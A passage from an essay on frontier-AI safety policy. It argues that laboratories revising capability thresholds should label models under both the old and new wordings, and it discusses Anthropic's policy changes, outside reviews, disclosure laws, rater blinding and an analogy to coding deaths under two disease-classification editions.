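Health statisticians have the same trouble with rare causes of death. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* compared the ninth and tenth editions using the 1996 deaths. In its smallest category, children who depended on medical technology, there were six deaths under each edition, which gave a ratio of 1.00 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 3.10. The interval appears to have been calculated as if the two counts came from different children, which probably makes it too wide, but six deaths are too few for a precise ratio under any method.

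Twelve files are more useful as individual cases than as a statistical sample. A reader can see without a significance test that the new wording cleared models 9, 10 and 11, and can ask the laboratory whether it meant to clear them.

### What current rules require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. Anthropic has to publish any new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. It also publishes copies of recent versions with the edits marked, and its August Risk Report has sections on the two thresholds Anthropic had revised since February. Outsiders can therefore compare the texts easily, but the policy does not require anyone to score earlier models under a new wording or to label new models under the old one.

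Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers would suit the person who settles disagreements. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. They receive the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess the company's reasoning and its redactions, but comparing old and new thresholds is not among their tasks under the policy.

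The duty to commission such a review depends on the label, so when the company made the automated-research threshold harder to cross in July, it also made a mandatory review less likely. The trust can still request one, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not done so for the new report.

Anthropic brought in reviewers anyway. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Yet the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the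 filing, concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. But the policy requires a review when a model crosses the threshold, and it is unclear whether it also requires one when the company as a whole does. A laboratory that publishes labels under two wordings would also have to specify whether each label describes a model or the company.

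The legal duties mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers that make a material change to their safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their frameworks. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. A developer can meet these duties with a well-written explanation, without testing how the change affects its labels.

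The alert thresholds in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework could also help. These are test results set low enough to warn the company before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the level itself. If a laboratory rewrote the upper level but left the alert threshold and its tests alone, outsiders would still have one unbroken series of results. They would lose it if the laboratory reset the alert threshold to match the new level, or if every model began to score at the top of the tests. Anthropic's policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible for automated research.

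### Secrecy, recognition and delay

Much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish because it could help someone build a weapon or help a competitor. The laboratory can still show the files to a few trusted raters and publish only their numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a precedent for this and shows its drawback. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledged was open to several interpretations.

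A laboratory's right to block publication is harder to defend than its right to redact. Anthropic removed nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report, but it could have vetoed the whole review. If a laboratory can suppress its raters' scores, outsiders may see only the convenient ones. The laboratory should promise before scoring begins to publish the scores whatever they are.

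The laboratory can partly compensate for having few models by adding invented evidence files. For Anthropic's May revision, these could describe the kinds of model that the two wordings label differently, such as one that greatly helps experts but cannot replace them. The files would test how raters apply the two wordings, but they would not show whether estimates had changed, because the invented models have no original assessments to compare against.

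Raters may recognize a model even if its name is removed. Anyone who follows the field would know which model achieved a 427-fold speedup on Anthropic's software test. Both wordings are public, so a specialist in AI policy would know which one is current. Biologists or engineers who do not follow AI policy would be better raters in this respect, although they may need more help to interpret the tests. After scoring, the laboratory could ask each rater to guess which model was tested and which wording is current. If those who guessed correctly scored differently from the others, the laboratory should report the difference.

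The work need not take long. If reading a file and answering the questions takes half a day, each rater in the example needs six working days. A laboratory that discovers its threshold is dangerously lax can adopt a stricter one immediately and score the old files afterward. The transition is harder when the old threshold was too strict, because the laboratory has to keep obeying it for several more models. That burden falls on the company that wants the change, which makes rewriting the threshold a less attractive way to get one particular model released.

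Some thresholds should change as people come to understand a threat better. Anthropic's July revision of its automated-research threshold may be an example. Anderson and colleagues describe new editions of the disease list as costly and disruptive, but essential for keeping up with medicine. The United States coded one year of deaths under both the old and new editions, then used only the new one. A laboratory with a few models a year needs a longer overlap, but it can eventually retire the old wording. If the threat has changed so much that raters can no longer apply the old wording to a new model, the laboratory can publish that finding in place of the second label.
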